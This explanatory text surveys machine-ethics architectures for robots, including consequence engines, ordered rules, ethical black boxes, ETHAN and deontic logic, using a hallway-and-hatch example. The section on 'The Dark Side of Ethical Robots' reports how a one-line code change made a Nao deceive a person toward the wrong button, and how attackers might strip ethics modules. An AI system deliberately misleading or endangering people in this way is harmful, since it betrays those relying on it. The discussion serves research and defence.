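The threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a distance of about 36 cm between the person and the danger. Every option that keeps the person farther away than this has a total above 0.75, and all other options have a total of 0.75 or less, so the robot's own safety can never justify letting the person come closer. Beyond the threshold, the two scores count equally, so the robot may accept a slightly lower score for the person in return for a larger gain in its own. The layer overrides the controller only if the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2.

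Four experiments tested the order of priority in Asimov's laws:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The robot's goal is the dangerous location, and the person stands still | Went to the safe location |
| The person orders the robot to the dangerous location | Went to the dangerous location |
| The person walks towards danger while the robot heads elsewhere | Intercepted the person, then resumed its journey |
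| As above, but the person has ordered the robot to go elsewhere | Intercepted the person, then obeyed |

In the third experiment, the robot ended up closer to the danger than the person it had stopped. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the layer did nothing. The person was standing still and was equally safe under both options, so the totals were equal and the robot obeyed.

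The researchers ran each situation only a few times, and they made interception easy by having the robot walk at up to 8 cm per second and the "person" at 3. A real person walking at an ordinary pace would reach the hatch long before this robot.

When researchers sent two proxy humans towards two different dangers, the robot saved the slower one, who was further from danger. The researchers had not foreseen this and accepted that people could regard it as unethical. The layer added the two people's scores together and chose the single action with the highest total. Suppose the robot could stop the slow person 70 cm from danger, for a score of 0.99, or the fast person 35 cm from danger, for a score of 0.73. The person left behind scores 0.08 in either case, so stopping the slow person gives the higher total. A sensible rescuer would start with the person closest to danger and then try to reach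 the other.

The robot also dithered when both proxy humans started at equal distances from it. It switched from one to the other in three of five trials, which led Winfield to call it "pathologically indecisive". The 0.2 margin could not prevent this, because it applied to the gap between the best and worst options, and two equally good rescues both beat the worst option easily. The paper's published version compares the best option with the second best, which is a mild form of commitment, since the robot changes course only for a clear improvement. But taken literally, that rule makes the robot carry on with its errand if two rescues tie at the outset, because neither is clearly better than the other.

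### How a sum can trade safety for a drink

According to Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, the e-pucks of 2014 calculated a weighted sum for each action instead of running their published if-then rule directly. The sum combined how close the action would bring the robot to its goal, whether it would put the robot or a proxy human in danger, and how close the robot would come to the proxy humans. The robot then chose the action with the highest total.

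The danger of such a sum is that a large gain in one term can make up for a loss in another. Take some invented numbers for the hallway, with progress towards the fridge and the person's safety each scored from 0 to 10:

| Action | Progress | Person's safety | Total with equal weights | Total with safety doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the fridge | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Intercept the person | 1 | 9 | 10 | **19** |

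With equal weights, the robot fetches the drink and lets the person fall. Doubling the weight on safety makes it intercept the person in this case, but not in a milder one. If the person would probably only stumble on the edge of the hatch, continuing might score 5 for safety. Continuing then totals 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 and intercepting totals 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, so the robot continues.

The weight on safety rules out such trades only if it makes the smallest possible difference in safety outweigh the largest possible difference in progress. If safety changes in whole points, any weight above 10 is enough. If it can differ by a hundredth of a point, the weight must exceed 1,000, and the robot will then abandon its errand over differences that may be just noise in the prediction.

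Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights can work like a veto, and that the 2014 group had chosen such weights. The e-puck therefore did not make the trade in the table. But it prioritized human life only because someone had set a weight high enough, and someone would have to recheck that weight whenever the scoring changed. Dennis and Fisher also describe the Nao's score as a weighted sum, although its switch between two formulas protects the person more strictly. Later work in Bristol replaced the totals with ordered rules, and Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the 2014 engine in a form they could examine with a model checker.

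### One changed line

The numbers can also be deliberately wrong. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield adapted the Nao's layer to a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. The arena had a correct button and a wrong one. The researchers told the robot with the layer which button was correct. The second Nao, again playing the human, walked towards one of the buttons without this information.

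About once a second, the layer compared five candidate actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing at the left or right button. Its simulator assumed that the person would go wherever the robot pointed. The scores used the same formula as before, with the wrong button in place of the danger. A single line of code then decided whose score counted:

| Version | Total | Behaviour |
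|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₕ | Points out the correct button if the person is heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q*ᵣ | Walks to the correct button itself, even if this blocks the person |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₕ | Points to the wrong button if the person is heading for the correct one |

Vanderelst and Winfield rightly call this result "hardly surprising", because any program that ranks options by a score will prefer the worst ones if someone reverses the score's sign. They edited their own code, so the experiment shows that the change is small but doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to make.

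The aggressive robot could mislead the person only because its simulator predicted that people follow its pointing. That prediction comes from the model of the person, not the ethical rule, so a robot that modelled its customers to sell them things would have the same potential for abuse. Vanderelst and Winfield nevertheless consider explicitly ethical robots "uniquely vulnerable", because so much of their behaviour depends on a few rules. This is a drawback of separating the ethics from the controller, since a module small enough to inspect on its own is also small enough to replace. However, one small module is easier to protect than rules scattered throughout a controller.

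They see no technical remedy for a dishonest manufacturer, and rely on standards and the fear of a scandal like Volkswagen's over diesel emissions. To guard against mistakes or mischief by users and support engineers, they recommend that robots have no adjustable ethics settings. This reverses their position in *An architecture for ethical robots*, which listed the freedom to give different users different settings as an advantage of a separate layer.

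Vanderelst and Winfield suggest protecting the rules from hackers by encrypting them or having the robot authenticate them with a secure server. If authentication fails, the robot shuts down in the 2016 version of the paper, but in the 2018 version it keeps working without its ethical rules. A household robot would then fetch the drink and roll past the person at the hatch. Shutting down would not save that person either, but the owner would notice that something was wrong. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that encryption or authentication would stop a determined attacker with stolen keys, and they call for regulation and legislation.

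They also became more pessimistic between the two versions. In 2016 they still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws governed their use. By 2018 they seriously doubted whether safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all. The experiments were the same in both versions, so the change reflects a different judgement about attackers rather than new evidence. Leaving the ethical layer out of a car or a household robot removes the rule that an attacker could corrupt, but it also means the robot won't make the detour to the hatch.

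### What a simulator cannot estimate

All these engines reduce ethics to distance from a hole, a dangerous location or a wrong button. Dennis and Fisher accept that simulation works for safety but argue that it cannot establish risks to a person's free will or autonomy. They think simulating flows of information might reveal privacy risks on social media, but probably not among a few relatives and health workers, where much depends on who is told what.

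A simulator can predict that the person in the hallway will reach the hatch in four seconds, but it cannot determine whether blocking a competent adult's path is disrespectful, or whether shouting "you can't see well enough to walk there!" in front of guests reveals something private.

Dennis and Fisher's alternative is the ethical arbiter. The controller sends it the options, and specialised modules called "evidential reasoners" each assess them for one ethical feature. A safety reasoner could be a consequence engine, while an autonomy reasoner might check whether the person already knows about the hatch. Each module turns its findings into logical statements or equations, and the arbiter applies explicit rules to them and sends the result to the controller. Dennis and Fisher also include a politeness reasoner, because social norms raise many of the same problems.

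Under this division, mainly the specialised modules need to make quick assessments, while the arbiter handles conflicts between features and keeps the reasoning open to inspection. Engineers could also verify the arbiter's rules separately from the accuracy of the evidence. But Dennis and Fisher have not settled whether that evidence should include how certain a module is, how severe the harm would be or how many people it would affect, nor whether modules may suggest new actions. It also isn't clear what counts as a single feature. One system they reviewed treats "readiness", which mostly means battery charge, as a feature alongside "good". They acknowledge that the architecture solves none of the practical challenges they identify, and someone would still have to build a module that can tell whether the person in the hall has seen the hatch.

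## Choosing between predicted outcomes by ordered rules

A consequence engine predicts where each action would leave the robot and the people near it, and the ethical layer must then use those predictions to choose an action. The first Bristol robots did this by adding up scores. The layer that Bremner and colleagues published in 2019 keeps the predictions separate and compares them in a fixed order. It compares the danger to the person first, and considers other factors only if more than one acceptable action remains. It can also generate its own candidate actions, which a robot needs to be able to consider options such as standing in front of the person.

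### One cycle of the layer

The layer has four modules: a simulation module (its consequence engine), a planner, a decision module and a log. They repeat the following cycle about once a second:

1. The controller sends the layer the tasks it is considering, along with its goal and the latest sensor data.
2. The simulation module simulates each task and measures the outcome.
3. The decision module checks how close to danger the person would come under each task. If every task lets them come too close, it signals the planner.
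4. The planner generates three more tasks, and the simulation module simulates those too.
5. The decision module selects the best task, and the controller's action level carries it out.

The simulation module attaches five metrics to each task: the person's distance from danger, the robot's distance from danger, the robot's distance from its objective, the time it would wait at an interception point before the person arrived, and the distance it would have to walk. Designers could add others, but each must be a number, and concerns such as free will, privacy and dignity are hard to quantify.

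The decision module is a small belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, although it has no goals (desires) of its own. Each rule has a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a body, which runs if the guard is true. When the module selects a task, it adds a belief that this is the current task, and the action level reads that belief to determine which task to carry out.

Bremner and colleagues wrote the agent in Python, using a library they built for the purpose. They chose Python because few roboticists know the specialist BDI languages, and combining two languages on one robot creates more opportunities for error.

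### Where the extra options come from

In the Bristol group's 2014 layer, the controller submitted every square of a grid as a possible destination, so the options always included a rescue. This works in a small arena, but in a house there are far too many possible actions to simulate. Rebuilding the controller to propose ethical detours would also defeat the purpose of a separate layer. Bremner and colleagues therefore put the planner inside the layer.

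The planner runs only if all the controller's proposals leave the person too close to danger. If one route to the fridge happens to cross the person's path and stop them, the planner does not run, even if there is a better way to intercept them. Danger to the robot alone never triggers the planner.

Once triggered, the planner projects the person's path and finds the earliest point on it that the robot can reach before they do. It then adds two more equally spaced points further along the path. Three options are few enough to keep the robot responsive. In the hallway, the first point would put the robot in front of the person as soon as possible, and the other two would put it closer to the cellar hatch. If the person walks too fast for the robot to get ahead of them, the planner can't find any such points.

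This is a clear advance on a governor, but the designers built their own solution into the planner. They assumed that the harm would come from someone walking to a fixed hazard and that the remedy was to stand in the way. The planner would never generate options such as shutting the hatch, calling out or fetching another member of the household, though any of these might be better than blocking an adult's path.

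Bremner and colleagues accept that their method does not generalise well, and doubt that it finds the best plan even in their own simple case. They suggest replacing it with Bayesian optimisation, a search technique that uses the options tried so far to choose which to try next. This technique needs a single score to improve, so someone would have to combine the metrics, a difficulty they acknowledge. The compromise seems tolerable because the score would only be used to find candidates, and the ordered comparison would still choose between them, though the search could miss a good candidate.

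### The order of comparison

The decision module compares every pair of tasks by the following list and selects the task that beats all the others:

| Step | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person's distance from danger | Asimov's first law |
| 2 | The robot's distance from the place where a human ordered it to go (skipped if there is no order) | Second law |
| 3 | The robot's distance from danger | Third law |
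| 4 | If the person is close to danger, how far the robot must walk; otherwise, how long it would wait for the person | Added by the designers |

The designers had practical reasons for the last step. A walking robot can fall over, so a shorter walk is more likely to succeed when the danger is close. When there is more time, arriving early gives the robot spare time in case its predictions are wrong.

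Steps 1 to 3 each have a threshold that defines "good enough". Let *d*(*a*) be the distance that task *a* would produce and θ the threshold. For distance from danger, where more is better:

**Task *a* beats task *b* if *d*(*b*) < θ and *d*(*a*) > *d*(*b*).**

Both inequalities are reversed for distance from an ordered destination, where less is better. In either case, a task can lose a step only by failing to meet the threshold. If both tasks meet it, they tie and the comparison moves to the next step. If both fail, the better one wins, however small the difference.

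The inequalities in the 2019 paper's printed formula are reversed. As printed, the formula ranks the task that leaves the person nearer to the hazard as better, which contradicts both the paper's prose and the robots' behaviour. In their supplementary material, Bremner and colleagues define the comparison as the prose does, although one proof there uses the printed formula. The rule given above follows the prose.

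### How a threshold can decide the outcome

Suppose the household robot is going to the fridge on its own schedule and nobody has given it an order. The danger threshold is 1.5 m for both the person and the robot. To keep the example short, take only two of the planner's interceptions:

| Task | Person's distance from the hatch | Robot's distance from the hatch |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the errand | 0.6 m | 2.5 m |
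| Near interception | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Far interception | 1.8 m | 0.8 m |

At step 1, continuing the errand fails the threshold, so the module ranks it below both interceptions. Both interceptions pass, so they tie, and the 20 cm difference between them doesn't affect the ranking. The module skips step 2. At step 3, both interceptions bring the robot within 1.5 m of the hatch, and the module chooses the near one because it leaves the robot farther from the hatch. The robot abandons its errand and carries out the near interception.

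With the person's threshold lowered to 0.5 m and everything else unchanged, all three tasks pass step 1, because even 0.6 m is enough. At step 3, continuing the errand is the only task that keeps the robot more than 1.5 m from the hatch, so the robot carries on to the fridge. If the planner's trigger uses the same threshold, the layer would never have generated the interceptions.

The laws and their order are the same in both cases, so part of the robot's ethics lies in the threshold. Someone who inspected only the rules would see that the person's safety comes first, but might miss the threshold at which it stops affecting the robot's choice. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are part of the robot's ethical behaviour, and argue that clear labels make their effect easy to see. A label such as "person's danger distance: 0.5 m" does this if the reader also knows how far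 a distracted person can stumble.

In the second case, the robot continues to the fridge because that keeps it away from the hatch. Without an order, progress towards its goal is not part of the comparison. The errand influences the choice only because the controller normally proposes tasks that serve it.

### Five trials with two Naos

In December 2017, Bremner and colleagues tested the layer on a Nao, with a second Nao standing in for the person. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 m and had two objects at the far end, one labelled dangerous and the other safe. The robot with the layer walked at about 4 cm per second and the stand-in at about 2. Bremner (2019) made the trial data public in *Verifiable autonomy*.

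The researchers counted anything within 1 m of the dangerous object as in danger, and set both danger thresholds at 1.5 m to allow for errors in the simulation. The first four trials repeat Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments, which used a single score. The researchers switched step 4 off for these trials and on for the fifth.

| Trial | Situation | What the robot did | Deciding comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
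| Self-preservation | The person stands still, and the robot's own goal is the dangerous object | Walked to the safe object | Robot's danger |
| Obedience | As above, but the person has ordered the robot to go there | Walked to the dangerous object | The order |
| Rescue | The person walks towards the dangerous object while the robot heads for the safe one | Intercepted the person, then went to the safe object | Person's danger, then robot's danger |
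| Rescue despite an order | As above, but the person has ordered the robot to the dangerous object | Intercepted the person, then obeyed | Person's danger came before the order |
| Rescue with step 4 | As in the third trial, with danger thresholds of 1 m | Intercepted the person nearer the danger, then went to the safe object | Waiting time |

In the third trial, the layer compared five tasks: walking to either object and the planner's three interceptions. Only the first two interceptions kept the person beyond the threshold, and the layer chose the first because it left the robot farther from danger. The simulation predicted the walking times inaccurately, so the robot reached the person from the side instead of waiting in front of them. The rescue still worked because the layer kept revising its target.

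The robot's reported behaviour in the fourth trial seems to conflict with step 2. The person had ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object, so the later of the two interceptions that kept the person safe was closer to the ordered destination. The printed ordering would select it without comparing how dangerous each interception was to the robot. But Bremner and colleagues say the robot initially behaved as it did in the third trial, where it aimed for the earlier point. Either the program departed from the printed order or the robot's behaviour in the two trials was only roughly similar.

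In the fifth trial, the researchers shrank the danger zone to half a metre and lowered the thresholds too, because step 4 would not otherwise have worked properly in such a small arena. The first two interception points now both kept the person and the robot far enough from danger, so the layer chose between them by waiting time. It picked the second point, which the person would take longer to reach. The robot arrived in time to stand directly in the person's path, a better interception than in the third trial, but it stopped the person much closer to the danger. This result required both the lower thresholds and step 4. With the old thresholds, the layer would have decided at step 3 based on the danger to the robot, and without step 4 the two points would have tied.

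Each reported result is a single trial, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several with the same settings. They give no success rate, so the results show that the layer can produce these behaviours but not how often it fails. By contrast, the 33 runs with two proxy humans in 2014 revealed a fault that a single well-chosen run would not have shown.

The robot also did little of the perception itself. Four external cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second, and the researchers specified to the layer which object was dangerous. As in the earlier Nao experiments, the "person" stopped half a metre from the other robot. The "person" would also have stopped that far from the dangerous object, because its collision detection covered objects too.

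The one-second cycle is a more serious problem in the hallway. Someone walking at an ordinary 1.3 m per second covers more than a metre between decisions, so they could cross most of the safety margin before the layer ran again.

It is also unclear what would happen after a rescue. Once the "person" stopped, the layer no longer classed it as in danger, and the robot continued on its way. A real person might wait for the robot to leave and then walk on towards the hatch. The layer should detect this in its next cycle, but the robot would have to get ahead of the person again.

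### Ordering or weighing

A strict order avoids the main problem with weighted sums, which is that a large gain on another metric can outweigh danger to the person. Designers can also add a new metric near the bottom of the list without changing the comparisons above it. People can follow such a list without doing arithmetic, and Bremner and colleagues checked one with a model checker.

Strictly ordered rules can sacrifice the robot for very little when every option is bad. Suppose the robot has noticed the person too late. If it continues to the fridge, the person ends up 0.60 m from the hatch and the robot is safe. If it tries to intercept the person, the person ends up 0.62 m from the hatch and the robot falls in. Both tasks fail the person's threshold, so the robot chooses to intercept because that leaves the person farther from the hatch. It destroys itself for a 2 cm difference that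 may be an error in the simulation.

Treating small differences as ties, the obvious repair, can make the ordering circular. Suppose three tasks would leave the person 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 m from the hatch, and differences below 7 cm are ignored. The first and second tie, as do the second and third, but the third beats the first. If the robot's safety breaks ties, and the robot is safest under the first task and least safe under the third, then the first beats the second and the second beats the third, while the third still beats the first. The decision module's rule fires only if one task beats all the others, so it would select nothing. A single fixed threshold avoids such cycles, which is a good reason to use one even though it is crude.

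Bremner and colleagues introduced the thresholds partly so that small changes in sensor readings would not change the robot's behaviour too much. They work well when both tasks are comfortably safe. But at the threshold, a prediction that wavers between 1.49 and 1.51 m can reverse the decision from one second to the next, and the comparison does not depend on what the robot was already doing.

The simulation also gives a single figure for each distance without indicating its reliability, so a confident prediction of 1.8 m counts the same as a wild guess. The only allowance for uncertainty is the half metre that the researchers added to the danger zone when they set the threshold, and this margin is the same for a slow walker across the room as for a running child.

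These objections apply to the method itself, so replacing Asimov's laws with better rules would not answer them. The laws serve only as an ethical code for testing, and they also have their own problems. Bremner and colleagues point out that the laws cannot resolve conflicts within a single law, such as when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

The laws also don't protect a person's own choices, because the first law outranks any order. If the owner is going down for a bottle of wine and tells the robot to get out of the way, the robot still puts keeping the owner away from the hatch first. An autonomy rule above the first law would let the owner pass, but it would need a metric for whether they know what they are doing. A fixed ranking of the rules might not be enough, since it seems right to override a small child but not the owner. Bremner and colleagues note that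 Dennis, Fisher and others had already worked on a system whose priorities depend on the context.

### Reading the log

The fourth module is an ethical black box, which records what the other three do. Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka had proposed such a device in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They argued that investigators would need a continuous record of a robot's sensor data and internal status to find out why it had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without a black box. Charisi and colleagues add that the record must include the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before the accident. Sensor data might show that the robot rolled past someone at the hatch, but not whether it failed to detect them or detected them and still selected the fridge.

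The 2019 layer records both kinds of data with time stamps. In the first version of the hallway example, a cycle's entries would look roughly like this:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Positions | Where the robot, the person and the hatch are |
| Candidate tasks | Continue, near interception, far interception |
| Metrics | The distances in the table above, with waiting times and walking distances |
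| Beliefs | The three tasks exist; new tasks were needed |
| Comparisons | Near beats continue on the person's danger; near and far tie on it; near beats far on the robot's danger |
| Result | The rule that fired, and "near interception" as the current task |

An investigator can read the explanation from these entries, starting at the bottom. The robot chose the near interception over continuing because continuing would have let the person come within 0.6 m of the hatch, and over the far interception because the near one kept the robot farther away. The layer used these same comparisons to make the choice, so the explanation gives the actual reasons for it. A log from the earlier score-based layers would give a total for each task, and the investigator would have to work out which term had decided the choice.

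If the layer had the wrong position for the hatch, the log would show sound reasoning based on that position, and the investigator would need other evidence to notice the error. The items Bremner and colleagues list also leave out the thresholds and the simulator's assumptions about people. To learn that the robot counted 0.6 m as safe, the investigator would need the version of the software running that day.

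Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) have since drafted an open standard for such recorders in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Data may flow only from the robot to the box, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. They also hope that the robot could use the record to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but it would then have to read from its own box, which conflicts with the one-way rule. They acknowledge this conflict in a footnote.

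The draft has a field for each decision and the reason for it, but the field is optional, as are those for sensors and motors. That makes sense for a standard meant to fit many different robots, but a manufacturer could comply without storing any reasons.

When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). If a family found an injured relative at the bottom of the cellar steps the next morning, a 30-second recorder would already have overwritten the accident.

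The black box's developers have tested it by staging accidents. In July 2022, volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot, a Pepper running a fixed behaviour. According to RoboTIPS (2022), the project behind the exercise, two experts in accident investigation and robot safety examined the scene, the witnesses and the logs, and correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident.

A later exercise gave a more mixed result. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton who scuffles with a colleague and later collapses while lifting a box. Every value in the log dropped to zero when the worker collapsed, so the investigators quickly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They could not establish whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm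 movement during the scuffle, but they had little confidence in that evidence because a fault had prevented the log from recording the muscle sensors.

The fault was an unscripted accident, which makes it a useful warning. But neither machine had an ethical layer, so nobody has yet shown in these exercises that an investigator can reconstruct an ethical decision from a log after something goes wrong.

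Investigators also need permission to read the log. Bremner and colleagues complain that some carmakers let only their own experts see the data from their vehicles' recorders, and argue that the need for outside scrutiny outweighs fears about liability. In a home, the owner may object as well as the manufacturer. The draft standard allows the box to store sound clips and camera images, so a record detailed enough to show why the robot left the person at the hatch might also contain sounds and images from a month of the family's private life. Charisi and colleagues left open how to protect that privacy, how much data the box should keep, and how often it should record.

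## Ethical rules built into the agent instead of a separate layer

In the designs described so far, one program controls the robot and another evaluates its actions. The alternative is to put the ethical rules into the program that makes the plans, so that possible harm affects which goals the robot adopts and how it pursues them. In the hallway, such a robot would take the danger to the person into account while deciding what to do next, instead of proposing "move to the fridge" for a separate program to check.

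In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher distinguish governor-style systems from global ones. A governor-style system keeps the ethics in one component, which constrains the rest of the software. The label here covers both the Bristol layers and Arkin's governor. In a global system, ethical reasoning is part of all the system's reasoning, and every decision counts as ethical, even which glass to take from the cupboard.

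Alves and colleagues designed, but had not yet implemented, a governor-style system for a driverless car. A separate ethical agent scores the car's possible plans and recommends one, but the car's driving program can reject the recommendation, so the agent is more an adviser than a governor. If the light is green but a pedestrian is hurrying across, braking scores 10 for keeping the pedestrian safe and driving on scores 9 for obeying the traffic rules, so the agent recommends braking. If another car is close behind, the two plans tie at 10 and the agent hands control to the human driver, who may not have time to respond effectively.

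Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, treats the choice as partly an engineering question. In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur et al., 2023), she and her colleagues accept that ethical reasoning must inform every decision in some settings, while a governor with transparent rules is enough in others.

### ETHAN and the least bad plan

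ETHAN is a programming language for BDI agents that adds ethical reasoning to the way an agent selects its plans. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues presented a first version in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* and a fuller one in a 2016 journal article. They used ETHAN to control a simulated unmanned civilian aircraft.

Programmers write the aircraft's ordinary plans in advance and verify that these plans follow the Rules of the Air, which pilots must obey. ETHAN assumes these plans are ethical. It compares plans on ethical grounds only when no ordinary plan applies or when the agent has tried one without success. The agent then requests new plans from an external planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate.

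An ethical policy ranks those concerns. Each entry has the form E(*c*, φ, *i*), where *c* is a context such as "landing", φ is a concern that matters in it, and *i* is the concern's rank. A higher rank means that violating the concern is worse. The ranking depends on the context because the same movement can have different effects. Moving ten metres to the left may hurt someone on the ground but be harmless in the air.

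To compare two plans, the agent in effect counts how many concerns of the highest rank each plan might violate. The plan with the lower count is more ethical. If the counts are equal, the agent moves down to the next rank, and if they are equal at every rank, the plans are equally ethical.

In one test case, which the developers worked out with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The planner returns three plans:

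| Plan | Concerns it might violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to its own aircraft; collision with airport hardware | 1 and 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to its own aircraft; collision with people | 1 and 3 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |

Continuing is eliminated at rank 4 and turning right at rank 3, so the aircraft turns left. It accepts two possible violations to avoid a single worse one, and the choice would be the same regardless of how many runway lights were broken.

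The rule records whether a plan might violate a concern, but not how severe or likely the violation would be. If the manned aircraft were almost clear of the runway, a remote chance of hitting it would count the same as a near certainty, and the unmanned aircraft would still turn left. The ordered rules of the 2019 Bristol layer at least compare distances.

The printed program for this case reverses the four ranks, giving 4 to damage to the aircraft itself and 1 to hitting a manned aircraft. With those ranks, the aircraft would continue straight ahead under the rule described in the text. This is probably an error in the listing, because the program for a mid-air example has its ranks in the correct order. The whole policy is four lines long, so a reader can find such a mistake.

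### Is ETHAN really built in?

Dennis and colleagues describe their governor as "effectively embedded within the agent". It acts while the agent is choosing a plan, whereas Arkin's governor acts on a proposal that the controller has already chosen. But another component still produces the plans and labels their ethical risks, and the agent only ranks the results, which is close to what a separate ethical layer does. The developers considered sending the policy to the planner and letting it return the best plan, which would have brought the ethics into the planning. They decided against it because the aircraft would have had to reveal its policy to the planner.

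The researchers wrote stand-ins for the external planners in each scenario, so the experiments tested the choice between labelled plans but not whether a real planner could label them correctly.

The hallway example shows another limit. Because the robot's plan for reaching the fridge applies and is working, ETHAN doesn't request other plans, and the robot keeps moving while the person walks into the hatch. A programmer could fix this with a rule that reacts to the danger. In the mid-air example, such a rule makes the aircraft leave its cruising phase and adopt the goal of avoiding a collision when it believes that another aircraft is approaching head-on. A household agent could likewise adopt the goal "keep the person safe" when it believes that someone is near an open hatch. This is an advantage over a governor that only blocks actions, although someone must still have thought of the hatch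 beforehand.

### A robot guarding a prisoner

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, want ethical reasoning to take the form of proof. Their group developed the deontic cognitive event calculus, a formal language in which a program can derive what a robot ought to do. "Deontic" refers to obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The "cognitive" part has operators for what an agent knows, believes and intends, and an event calculus represents actions and their effects over time. A typical statement has the form

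O(χ, *a*, α)

and means that in context χ, agent *a* is obliged to perform action α. An automated theorem prover looks for a chain of valid steps from the robot's information to such a statement.

The group used the calculus to study akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) gives the human example of Jones, who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out, earnestly wants not to, and does it anyway.

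*Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, by Dennis and Slavkovik, describes a robot that is attacked by a prisoner of war it is guarding and must decide whether to retaliate with violence. The robot has one module for self-defence and another for managing detainees. Suppose the self-defence module recommends disabling any attacker, while the detainee module contains a duty not to harm prisoners. Each is reasonable alone, but if the self-defence module can move the arm without a check against the detainee module, the robot strikes a prisoner whom, by its own rules, it ought not to harm.

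A reasoner with access to both modules could derive the conflict before the arm moves:

1. The robot believes that its attacker is a prisoner in its custody.
2. It is obliged not to harm prisoners in its custody.
3. Retaliating would harm this prisoner.
4. It is therefore obliged not to retaliate.

Bringsjord's group concludes that the architecture underneath the modules must be capable of ethical reasoning, so that it can predict and prevent such conflicts.

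In the hallway example, a programmer could use the cognitive operators to give the robot a duty to warn only when it believes the person does not know the hatch is open. Someone going down for wine would then get no warning. The robot would still need a way to find out what the person knows, which the calculus does not provide.

### Ethics in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, extend the argument to robots whose owners add software from different suppliers. They imagine a hospital robot caring for a poor, terminally ill patient. The hospital installs an "empathy" module that obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs. A second module gathers information and has found that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot's general knowledge supplies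 the rest:

1. To take care of a patient who needs money, the robot must give him money.
2. To give money, it must have money.
3. It can get money by selling drugs or by some other, legal activity.
4. No legal activity is available, so it must sell drugs.
5. Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Checking each module separately reveals no problem. The empathy module contains no information about money, the information module imposes no duty, and the ban on illegal acts belongs to the robot as a whole. A theorem prover found the contradiction when Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave it all the statements together.

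They therefore require every robot operating system to include an "ethical substrate", a reasoning system that must approve every action. Ideally it would also approve every change to the robot's software. If a new module creates a contradiction, the substrate could block it or search for the smallest change that makes the whole set of statements consistent again.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's other reason is security. If the ethical software runs above the operating system, someone who steals a military robot can delete that software and keep the rest. They stipulate that a substrate would make this impossible, but they don't show how. A skilled thief might replace the operating system too, so the substrate would also need protection in the hardware.

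The substrate sits between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level programs, much as Arkin's governor sits in front of the actuators. In that sense it is a separate layer placed very low down, which makes "built in" an awkward description. It counts as global because it checks every action and every module together, whereas Arkin's governor checks only lethal force.

Nobody had built the full version when the chapter appeared. The group's existing system used ethical reasoning only when a situation seemed ethically charged, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this does not meet their own requirement. To save time, the system tried fast, shallow rules first, then an analogy with an earlier decision, and only then the slower calculus, followed if necessary by a version that could handle statements about what would have happened otherwise. If a person were three steps from a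 hatch, the robot might not have time to get past the shallow rules.

### HERA: two theories in one hallway

Both ETHAN and a robot with an ethical substrate need someone to choose the ethics first. HERA, the hybrid ethical reasoning agent built by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, lets the user choose among several ethical principles and apply them to the same situation. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, HERA builds a model of each available action, containing the action's overall utility, the people it affects for better or worse, and whether each of them is an end of the action or only a means to it.

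HERA applies each principle to this model differently. Under utilitarianism, it selects the action with the highest total utility. The principle of double effect allows an action with a harmful side effect if its good consequences outweigh the bad ones, but the agent must not intend the harm, even as a means to something good. HERA turns this principle into a logical formula and vetoes any action that fails it. It can do the same with Kant's categorical imperative.

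Suppose the person in the hallway is now so close to the hatch that the robot can stop them only by bumping into them. It could also call out, but they might not hear in time. Here are some invented scores:

| Action | Good consequences | Bad consequences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the fridge | Drink arrives on time (1) | None | 1 |
| Call out | Some chance that the person is safe (5) | Drink arrives late (−1) | 4 |
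| Bump into the person | Person is safe (10) | Person is struck (−2), drink arrives late (−1) | **7** |

The utilitarian robot bumps into the person. The double-effect robot is not allowed to, because striking the person is how it would stop them. It is allowed to either call out, since the late drink is only a side effect, or continue to the fridge, since that action has a positive total and no intended harm. Double effect only rules options out, so the designers need a further rule, such as "take the best of the permitted actions", to make the robot call out.

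The verdict depends heavily on how the designers describe the situation. If they score the bruise but not the bump itself, the harm becomes a side effect of stopping the person, and double effect permits the bump. If they score the fall as a −10 consequence of continuing, that option fails as well.

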